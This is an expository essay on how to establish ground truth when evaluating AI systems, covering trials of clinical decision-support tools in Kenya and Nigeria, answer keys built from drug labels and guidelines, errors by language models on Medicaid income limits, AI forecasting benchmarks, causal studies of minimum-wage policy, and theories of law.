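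The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the 80 or so extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden throughout the follow-up period if screening had not found them. Finding them early may have helped those women, or some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are less likely to become dangerous. Settling the question would require counting deaths over many more years. This trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and took until January 2026 to report its interval cancers.

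### One tool in Kenya, two verdicts

Expert ratings and patient outcomes can lead to quite different conclusions about the same AI tool. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for a serious problem. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

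*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

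Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so it doesn't explain the result. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and a fuller note can make the same treatment look like better care. But the raters also found fewer wrong medicines with the tool, which longer notes can't easily explain.

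Patients' own reports were less encouraging. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Whether patients looked for help elsewhere was also a poor proxy for the quality of their care, because 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate medicines did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicines they felt they needed.

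In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial that mainly measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool decided which cases counted as failures, so even this outcome depended partly on expert judgment.

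Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A value below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point different ways

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or about 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups of patients ended up spread unevenly across the clinics, which probably explains the reversal. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, with or without the tool, the raw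 totals make the tool look worse than it is.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,200 (2.0%) |

The tool has a lower failure rate at each clinic but a higher one overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failure is more common. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and, as far as possible, patients of the same clinician. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is still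 too imprecise to show that the tool works.

### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer failures

The two Kenyan studies also differed in ways other than their reference. Both tested version 2 of AI Consult, but Penda was still revising it during the first weeks of the 2025 study, and the trial used a later release of GPT-4o. In the 2025 study, managers also coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved, while the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Coaching may matter a good deal, because the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, before coaching began. The trial also started four days after the earlier study ended, in the same chain of clinics, so some clinicians in the group without the tool may already have learned from it.

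These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the two references also gave different results within the trial. Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits and again preferred those written with the tool. For example, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool.

A better explanation is that errors are common and treatment failures are rare. The 2025 figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of the trial's patients. Most of these errors evidently make no difference within 14 days. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves.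 Other errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, may do harm only years later.

### The cost of outcome evidence

Rare outcomes also make trials expensive. As a rough rule, each arm of a trial needs 16p(1 − p)/d² patients, where p is the failure rate without the tool and d is the difference in that rate the trial is meant to detect. The factor of 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this clustering by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5.

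| Change to detect | Needed per arm | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 3,136 patients | 4,704 patients |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 12,544 patients | 18,816 patients |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.8% | 78,400 patients | 117,600 patients |
| Errors in notes fall from 57% to 50% | 800 notes | 1,200 notes |

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Its best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and confirming an effect of that size would have taken about four times as many patients. To detect a 10% relative reduction, from 2% to 1.8%, a trial would need nearly 80,000 patients per arm before allowing for clustering, and about 235,000 in total after allowing for it. At the trial's pace of 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, enrolment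 would take more than five years, and by then the clinics would probably be using a different model. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, so almost all the expense is in testing whether it helps.

Reviewing notes takes about a hundredth as many cases, which is why it is popular. But a developer who relies on it assumes that better notes lead to better health, and the trial could neither confirm nor rule out a modest effect of that kind.

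### Three references for the same care plans

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) compared three references directly in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. They could then revise each plan after a language model commented on it. The researchers therefore had an unassisted and an assisted plan for every patient, which solves the counterfactual problem for the plans but not for health outcomes, because a physician at the clinic treated every patient and nobody carried out either plan.

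That physician had examined the patient independently, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Three academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the written plans for 59 of them. The researchers picked these 59 because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as especially harmful, or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

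The unassisted plans had plenty of room for improvement by all three references. The on-site physicians found errors in 64% of them. The health workers also planned malaria tests for 54% of patients in a season when 2.6% had the disease, and they missed nearly all the cases of anaemia.

The on-site physicians' assessments and the laboratory tests also indicated that the model's comments helped little. According to the physicians, the share of plans with an error fell by 0.9 percentage points, a change that chance could easily explain. Missing medicines became slightly less common, but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The laboratory results support the physicians' finding about useless tests. With the model's help, health workers added a net 42 tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia, of which two were positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have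 been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming that the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

In the remote reviewers' ratings of the 59 patients, assistance cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. In the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients, the drop was only 3.6 points, which again could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the remote reviewers expected larger health gains from this than the on-site physicians did.

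It isn't obvious who was right. The remote reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that the patients would keep up the treatment. The laboratory results showed that the on-site physicians, too, had failed to order tests for most patients with a urinary tract infection or anaemia. A laboratory test can settle whether a patient has anaemia, but finding out whether the extra attention to blood pressure was worthwhile would require following the patients for years.

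### Drug labels and guidelines as answer keys

Few evaluations of medical AI follow patients. From a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, Kaul and Khurshid examined the 789 that nominally dealt with treatment. In 702 of these (89%), the reference was a guideline or human opinion rather than patient outcomes. Only 16 of the 4,609 were treatment benchmarks that drew on real outcomes and that other researchers could reuse. Kaul and Khurshid similarly criticize HealthBench, a benchmark whose ground truth consists entirely of clinicians' opinions.

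Drug labels are convenient for building benchmarks because they are free, detailed and official. A label can settle whether a regulator has approved a drug for a condition. It is much less informative about whether the drug works for other conditions, because labels don't discuss unapproved uses. Doctors often prescribe drugs for these uses, which make up 30 to 80% of prescriptions in some fields.

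Kaul and Khurshid illustrate the problem with a published case. A 28-year-old woman had been in hospital nine times in a year with inflammation of the pancreas. She carried one altered copy of CFTR, the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, but had not been diagnosed with the disease. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the inflammation resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was that ivacaftor is "effective, with low certainty". They then gave several Google Gemini models the drug's label and the prompts that RxQA, a benchmark based on drug labels, uses to check its answers. The models confirmed the wrong answer, "ineffective".

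When the models also had the published case report, they chose the correct answer. They still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose illness was clearly due to alcohol, so the report did not just make them answer that ivacaftor works for every patient. This suggests that the error came from using the label as ground truth rather than from the models' reasoning. The result doesn't show that RxQA contains such an error, because pharmacists also review its questions.

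One recovery is weak evidence that ivacaftor works, since the woman might have recovered without it. Kaul and Khurshid accept that their cases are borderline, but reply that they have to be, because a mistake in an answer key can be found only where published evidence happens to contradict it. The argument doesn't really depend on the woman's recovery, because it is a mistake to infer that the drug would be ineffective just because the label doesn't list her condition.

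Guidelines address the choice between treatments, but they are written for typical patients and can take years to update. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who often failed to take her medicines. One of them, diltiazem, had made her ankles swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling had worsened her potassium deficiency. Doctors call this use of one drug to treat another's side effects a prescribing cascade. Her clinician replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her other medicines. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines and other authoritative documents, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. Its advice suited heart failure in general but missed the cause of her swelling, as did two versions of ChatGPT for medical use.

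This too is a single case, but a larger study also suggests that following guidelines doesn't guarantee safe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 responses from an earlier version of AI Consult. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of the responses contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed, so the experts' ratings again differed from the outcomes.

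### Learning from outcomes that already exist

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train medical AI on records that link treatments to patient outcomes, and to test it against randomised trials. But outcomes are slow to appear, noisy and confounded. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, for instance, so hospital records can show more deaths among people taking a drug that saves lives. A model trained on those records without correction might learn not to recommend the drug. One remedy, called target trial emulation, is to select and compare patients from the records as if they had enrolled in a trial, but it can correct only for differences between patients that the records contain.

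Kaul and Khurshid propose testing models by having them predict the results of completed trials. Randomisation deals with the confounding and the outcomes are already known, but small trials remain noisy and many trials exclude the kinds of patients doctors see every day. The results may also have been in a model's training data, so the fairest questions would come from trials that reported after it was trained. Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for large-scale training, and that the shift may take years.

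The proposal works best for claims about established treatments, because thousands of trials have already tested those treatments. It helps less with the claim that a new AI tool improves patients' health, because someone still has to run a trial to test it.

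## Statistics, forecasts and causal studies in policy

Researchers could test the Kenyan clinics' AI tool by randomly choosing which clinicians used it. But a legislature that raises the minimum wage usually raises it for every employer in the state on the same day, leaving no unaffected employers there for comparison. This makes claims about a policy's effects hard to check, though other claims about it can be much easier to check. Suppose a state raises its minimum wage from $12 to $14 an hour and an AI system writes a briefing about it. The briefing could contain five kinds of claim.

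| Kind of claim | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule says | The minimum wage is $14 an hour | The law in force in that state on that date |
| What a statistic is | Restaurants in the state employed 200,000 people in March | The statistical agency's figure, for a stated definition and release |
| What will happen | Unemployment in the state will be above 5% in December | The December figure, once the agency publishes it |
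| What a policy caused | The rise cost 1,000 restaurant jobs | A comparison with similar places that had no rise |
| What ought to be done | The state should raise the wage again | Evidence about the factual premises, but nothing for the choice of goal |

### What a rule says

The minimum wage is an institutional fact, so the law determines it. But the question "What is the minimum wage?" has no single answer until it specifies the state, the date and the type of worker, since many states set a lower rate for workers who receive tips. *GT-FENG* (General Theory of Factual Evaluation and Normative Grounding; Feng, 2026) describes each such fact by four coordinates: the quantity, the jurisdiction, the time and the definition. An answer is correct only if it equals the value that the rule sets for the exact combination in the question. For example, $12 could be wrong for a state today even though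 it was right last year and may still be right in a neighboring state.

The framework is mainly for analysing wrong answers. For each one, the evaluator lists every documented rule with the same value as the answer and notes which of the rule's coordinates differ from those in the question. If some matches come from another state and others from an earlier year, the answer counts as ambiguous.

The main test in *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) uses questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. States set their own income limits, which official tables express as percentages of the federal poverty level. The test asks for three of these limits as of July 2025 in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, for 153 questions in total. The answer key came from an official data book and agreed with an independent source on 101 of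 the 102 values compared. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered from memory, with little or no reasoning. They gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants in 48 to 68% of their responses, but for parents in only 21 to 28%.

Claude incorrectly gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, and it equals Oklahoma's 2022 limit under a different reporting convention, which adds five points for income the state doesn't count. An evaluator who had only the current limits would conclude that Claude had confused Oklahoma with Iowa. If the evaluator also had the older data books, they couldn't tell whether Claude had the wrong state or the wrong year.

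The table below counts the wrong answers that matched only other states' limits. It includes only answers that a model gave both times Feng asked.

| Records the evaluator holds | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Other states' current limits | 37 | 47 |
| Also three earlier editions and the other convention for the state in question, and common federal thresholds | 16 | 32 |
| Also that state's limits in every edition from 2018 to 2024 | 10 | 25 |
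| Also every other number in that state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

The models' answers and the number correct are the same in every row, but the diagnosis of the wrong answers changes. Across nine models, the share of wrong answers that matched only other states fell from 58.6% to 33.1% as the records grew.

Part of that fall is coincidence, because a longer list of numbers will match more answers by chance. To estimate how much, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the count. The share fell by 25.5 percentage points with the real answers and by 15.2 with the shuffled ones. The difference, about 40% of the fall, reflects a tendency for wrong answers to match the records of the state in question, mostly in four of the nine models.

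Incomplete records can also produce a false diagnosis. In another test, Feng put a misleading reference entry before the question, so the source of the error was known. For 38 questions, the entry gave the state's own limit from 2018. Among the answers that repeated this entry, the method wrongly attributed half to another state when the evaluator's records held only other states' current limits.

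Developers need to know which error a model is making, because mixing up states needs a different fix from remembering old law. Letting a model look up the law doesn't necessarily prevent errors about dates. Feng also analysed 11 models' answers to questions about French tax amounts on past dates, when the models could search only the current tax code. Of 2,027 wrong answers, 59.9% gave an amount that appears in today's version but not in the version that applied on the date in question, so a reader who followed up such an answer would find the amount in a real statute.

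Even the Medicaid key is not an exact copy of the rule, because the data book's publisher converts the parents' limits from dollars into percentages. No second source checks the conversion.

### What a statistic is

When a statistical agency reports that restaurants employ 200,000 people, it is estimating something that exists independently of its report, whereas a legislature makes the minimum wage $14 by enacting it. The agency's estimate depends on what it counts. Suppose a restaurant employs 100 people for 30 hours a week each, and after the minimum wage rises it keeps all of them but cuts their hours to 28. Total hours worked fall from 3,000 to 2,800 a week, or by 6.7%. The claim that the restaurant cut employment is then false if employment means the number of people employed, but arguably true if it means hours worked.

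Agencies also revise their figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimates each month's change in jobs from the employers who have replied to its survey so far. It revises the estimate over the next two months as late replies arrive, and once a year it adjusts its figures to match tax records that cover nearly all employers.

Suppose the first release shows that our state's restaurants gained 2,000 jobs in the month of the wage rise, and the final release shows that they lost 1,000. The claim "restaurant employment rose that month" is right against the first release and wrong against the final one. The claim "the agency reported a rise" remains true, because it is about the first release. A model whose training data ended between the two releases will probably give the old figure. An answer key written at the same time will mark that figure correct and penalise a model that looked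 up the revision.

A key for statistics therefore needs two dates: the month the figure describes and the day the agency released it. GT-FENG has only one time coordinate, although Feng allows evaluators to add others.

The final release is usually more accurate, but it isn't always the right reference. A claim that legislators ignored falling employment when they voted in June should be checked against the figures they could have seen at the time. If a law ties next year's minimum wage to a published inflation figure, that figure normally sets the wage even if the agency later finds a mistake in it.

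### What will happen

Nobody can look up the answer to a forecast about the future in advance. When an AI is tested on past events, such as completed clinical trials, it could find the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting competitions, is therefore skeptical of claims that AI beats top forecasters when they are based on such tests.

A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 80% was right or wrong, so evaluators score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (o − p)². Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

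| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in the state will be above 5% in December | 80% | Happened | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 |
| The legislature will repeal the wage rise this year | 30% | Didn't happen | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |
| A neighbouring state will raise its minimum wage this year | 60% | Didn't happen | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |
| Brier score | | | 0.49 ÷ 3 = 0.16 |

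Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance and says so expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Hurricane tracks show how well forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Forecasters predict the position of a storm's centre up to five days ahead, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (10 September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that, for the season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. The article already includes track errors for Hurricane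 Lowell, which had passed Hawaii earlier that week.

Even here, evaluators have to decide what to measure. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Lowell, but its forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had homed in on the track faster. Local 10 notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials deciding whether to evacuate an area need a steady forecast.

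AI systems have recently come close to the best human forecasters on political and economic questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI bots answers the same questions as ten professional forecasters, the Pros. Wilson (2026) reports the latest results, from 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

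Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval for the spring tournament that runs from the bots being 4.87 points behind the Pros to 2.37 points ahead. This rules out a gap like the previous year's, but a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the two teams are equal. Both teams answered 99 questions in the same period, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

The evidence from ForecastBench, another leading benchmark, is more contested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Less than a year earlier, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. However,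 the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that in 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August demonstrably beat the price they were given. The 527 include the superforecasters' median forecast, so the finding is more a reason to doubt that these questions can identify skill than an argument against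 AI.

Good Judgment also cites the US Federal Reserve's interest rate cut in September 2025. Superforecasters were 100% sure it would happen, while an AI system at one point put the chance below 90%. But a forecast of 89% would have scored only 0.012, against 0 for certainty, and one event can't show whether the extra confidence reflected skill. The Metaculus result is better evidence of near-parity, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same months.

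Those questions were also short-term. Typical ones in the spring asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Policy forecasts often take much longer to resolve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Its 38 "near-term" questions had resolved only by mid-2025.

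Policy forecasts can also be hard to score because the question is ambiguous. If a question asks whether a state will raise its minimum wage by the end of 2028, and in 2027 the legislature passes a rise that takes effect in 2029, both "yes" and "no" are defensible. A question about restaurant employment has to specify whether it measures people employed or hours worked, and which data release counts. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that users of prediction markets constantly exploit such gaps. Metaculus left annulled questions and those with resolution problems out of its spring comparison. This is fair to the forecasters, but the scores then cover only questions that resolved without such problems.

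### What a policy caused

A forecast can be accurate and still mislead about causes. Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that restaurant employment will be higher a year from now if the state raises its minimum wage. The legislature may be more likely to approve the increase during an economic boom, which may create more jobs than the increase destroys. Alexander distinguishes such conditional forecasts from causal ones, and points out that prediction markets can pay out only on observable events. Nobody can observe the same state in the same year without the wage increase.

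Alexander suggests that an AI system could approximate a causal forecast by making conditional forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the policy. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. To find out, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can observe the outcome with and without the change, but it is not yet known whether skill at Freeciv carries over to real economies.

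For real policies, the best check is again a randomised trial, such as a lottery for places on a training scheme. A trial of a minimum wage would be harder, even if the law allowed it. If only a few restaurants had to pay $14, they might lose customers to cheaper rivals. They would probably lose fewer if every restaurant had to pay it, so the trial could overestimate the job losses from a statewide rise.

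Researchers therefore often rely on natural experiments, in which something other than the researcher exposes one group to a policy and leaves a similar group alone. Suppose the average restaurant in our state has 20.0 employees before the wage rise and 20.4 after it, while the average restaurant just across the border goes from 20.0 to 21.0. Employment grew by 0.6 less in our state, so the estimated effect of the wage rise is a loss of 0.6 jobs per restaurant. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the policy both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can verify this directly, but similar trends in earlier years make it more plausible.

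The economists David Card and Alan Krueger made this comparison after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, using fast-food restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison group. They found no loss of jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher later repeated it with payroll records instead of Card and Krueger's telephone survey, and found a loss.

Researchers can disagree even when they have the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) recruited 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team received answers to six survey questions about the role of government, from 31 countries between 1985 and 2016, along with figures on immigration. The teams submitted their plans before running their analyses, and every researcher who finished became a co-author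 whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding to publish.

The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in total.

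| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence rejects the hypothesis | 54 | 61% |
| The evidence supports the hypothesis | 23 | 26% |
| These data can't test the hypothesis | 12 | 13% |

To try to explain the variation, Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 decisions that at least three teams had in common, such as which countries to include and how to measure support, and surveyed the researchers about their expertise and prior beliefs. These factors left 95.2% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. Some of the disagreement was over wording, because each team decided for itself what counted as support or rejection, and "reject" often meant only that the results were inconclusive.

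Political views may also have played a part. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reanalysed the same experiment and reported that teams of pro-immigration researchers found more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. In the published article, Borjas and Breznau (2026) attribute about two-thirds of the difference to combinations of five design choices. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that the result depends on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, and that correcting the error leaves the result no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau have published a rebuttal.

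A single study is therefore a poor answer key for a causal claim. If a benchmark had used one of the 89 conclusions, chosen at random, as its key, an AI system that rejected the hypothesis would have had a 61% chance of being marked correct, even though the evidence was the same for every conclusion. As with replications, the range of credible estimates is a better reference than a single verdict. Immigration may be an unusually hard case, because the hypothesis was vague and the data came from surveys rather than an experiment. Breznau and colleagues note that experiments often leave researchers with fewer decisions to make.

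### What ought to be done

Suppose everyone accepts the same estimates for our state. The wage rise gives 50,000 workers another $2 an hour, and 1,000 others lose their jobs because of it. If each of them works 1,500 hours a year, the first group gains $150 million a year and the second loses $18 million, or $18,000 each. Someone who cares most about the total earnings of low-paid workers will probably favour the rise, but someone who thinks a policy should never take $18,000 from a poor person to give $3,000 each to others may oppose it. No further data about wages or jobs would show that either of them is mistaken.

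Evidence can refute many arguments about what to do, because they usually depend on factual premises. If someone opposes a minimum wage rise only because it would eliminate 20,000 jobs, good evidence that it would eliminate 1,000 removes that reason. A checker can also test a recommendation if its goal is clear. "The state should raise the minimum wage" has no ground truth by itself, but if the goal is to increase the total earnings of low-paid workers, then whether the rise would do so is a causal question, and a natural experiment can provide evidence for or against it.

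Some value judgments are harder to spot because they look like statistics. One example is "A full-time worker on $14 an hour earns less than a living wage." An agency can confirm the worker's pay and the local price of rent and food, but whether a living wage should also cover a car, a holiday or the cost of raising two children depends on what one thinks a worker is owed.

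## Legal authority and what it can settle

Although law is made of words, it can supply a non-linguistic ground truth, because a statute or a judgment has force through official acts, such as a vote or a signature. Anyone can check in the official record whether those acts took place. It is often much harder to say what follows from them for a particular person, and philosophers of law disagree about whether there is always a fact to check.

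### Enactment, repeal and judgment

Someone who buys a defective phone in a London shop can make the seller repair or replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* traces this right to two official acts. The EU adopted a directive, and the UK Parliament adapted its legislation to match. Buyers did not have this specific right before those acts, and Parliament could now abolish it because the UK has left the EU. An AI system that tells a buyer about the right is partly making a historical claim, that these acts took place and no later act has undone them.

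Not every vote makes law, however, so a legal system needs a rule for determining which acts do. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the rule of recognition. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* describes it as a custom among officials about what they treat as a source of law, and says it exists only because they practise it. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* lists two other rules in Hart's theory, one for changing laws and one for deciding whether someone has broken them.

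Canada shows why official custom matters. The UK Parliament created the Canadian constitution of 1982 by passing an act. If it voted tomorrow to repeal that constitution, Canadian law would stay the same, however well the repeal was worded. Hart would say this is because Canadian officials don't treat such votes as a source of their law. So a checker relies on two facts: that the act took place and that local officials recognise acts of that kind. In a stable country people rarely dispute the second fact, which is why looking up a statute usually works.

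### Three theories and an electric scooter

Suppose a city ordinance reads "No vehicles in the park" (an example adapted from Hart), and no court has ruled on whether it covers electric scooters. An AI system tells a user that the ordinance bans them. Three well-known theories of law differ on what could show that the system is right.

For Hart, the ground truth is whatever the recognised sources establish. They establish that the ordinance bans lorries, because anyone applying it would call a lorry a vehicle. But they leave open whether a scooter is a vehicle, so a judge would have to choose. Until then, the correct answer is that the law is unsettled. Dorf on Law's *Is the Right Answers Thesis Superfluous?* (2010) adds that, on this view, an authoritative ruling makes the law clear until someone with the power to change it does.

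*The Path of the Law*, by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes (1897), recommends looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. Holmes defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Under this definition, the claim about scooters is a forecast, and a ruling would be its ground truth. An evaluator could score the claim only if somebody took a scooter rider to court.

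Law can't consist only of predictions about how judges will rule, because a judge deciding the scooter case learns nothing from a forecast of her own ruling. The encyclopedia's article on positivism makes a related objection to older theories that reduced law to commands and threats. A legal duty can't be just the likelihood of punishment, because people treat the duty as a reason for punishing those who break it. These objections matter less for checking AI advice, since a user who asks about scooters may well just want to know whether they will be fined.

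In *No Right Answer?* (1978), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have right answers. He argued partly from logic that either the ordinance bans scooters or it doesn't, so one side must be right. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) calls this argument an important preliminary step and notes that it depends on how one defines the negation of a legal claim. A follower of Hart can reply that "the law bans scooters" and "the law permits scooters" may both be false if the law contains nothing about them.

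Dworkin's more substantial argument is that principles help determine the legal effect of enactments. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case, a young man had murdered his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him profit from his crime. Similarly, whether the ordinance bans scooters depends on the principles that best justify it and the law around it. It does if the best justification is protecting people on foot from fast machines, but probably doesn't if the best justification is keeping out noise and fumes.

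| Theory | What would check the claim | Status of "the ordinance bans scooters" before any ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | The sources that officials recognise | Not established, because the law is unsettled |
| Holmes | What a court does | A forecast that may never resolve |
| Dworkin | The best interpretation of the law as a whole | Already true or false, though only argument can show which |

An evaluator's choice of legal theory therefore affects the scores. If an AI system answers that the question is unsettled, a follower of Hart would mark the answer correct, a follower of Holmes would ask for a probability, and a follower of Dworkin would say the system hasn't answered the question.

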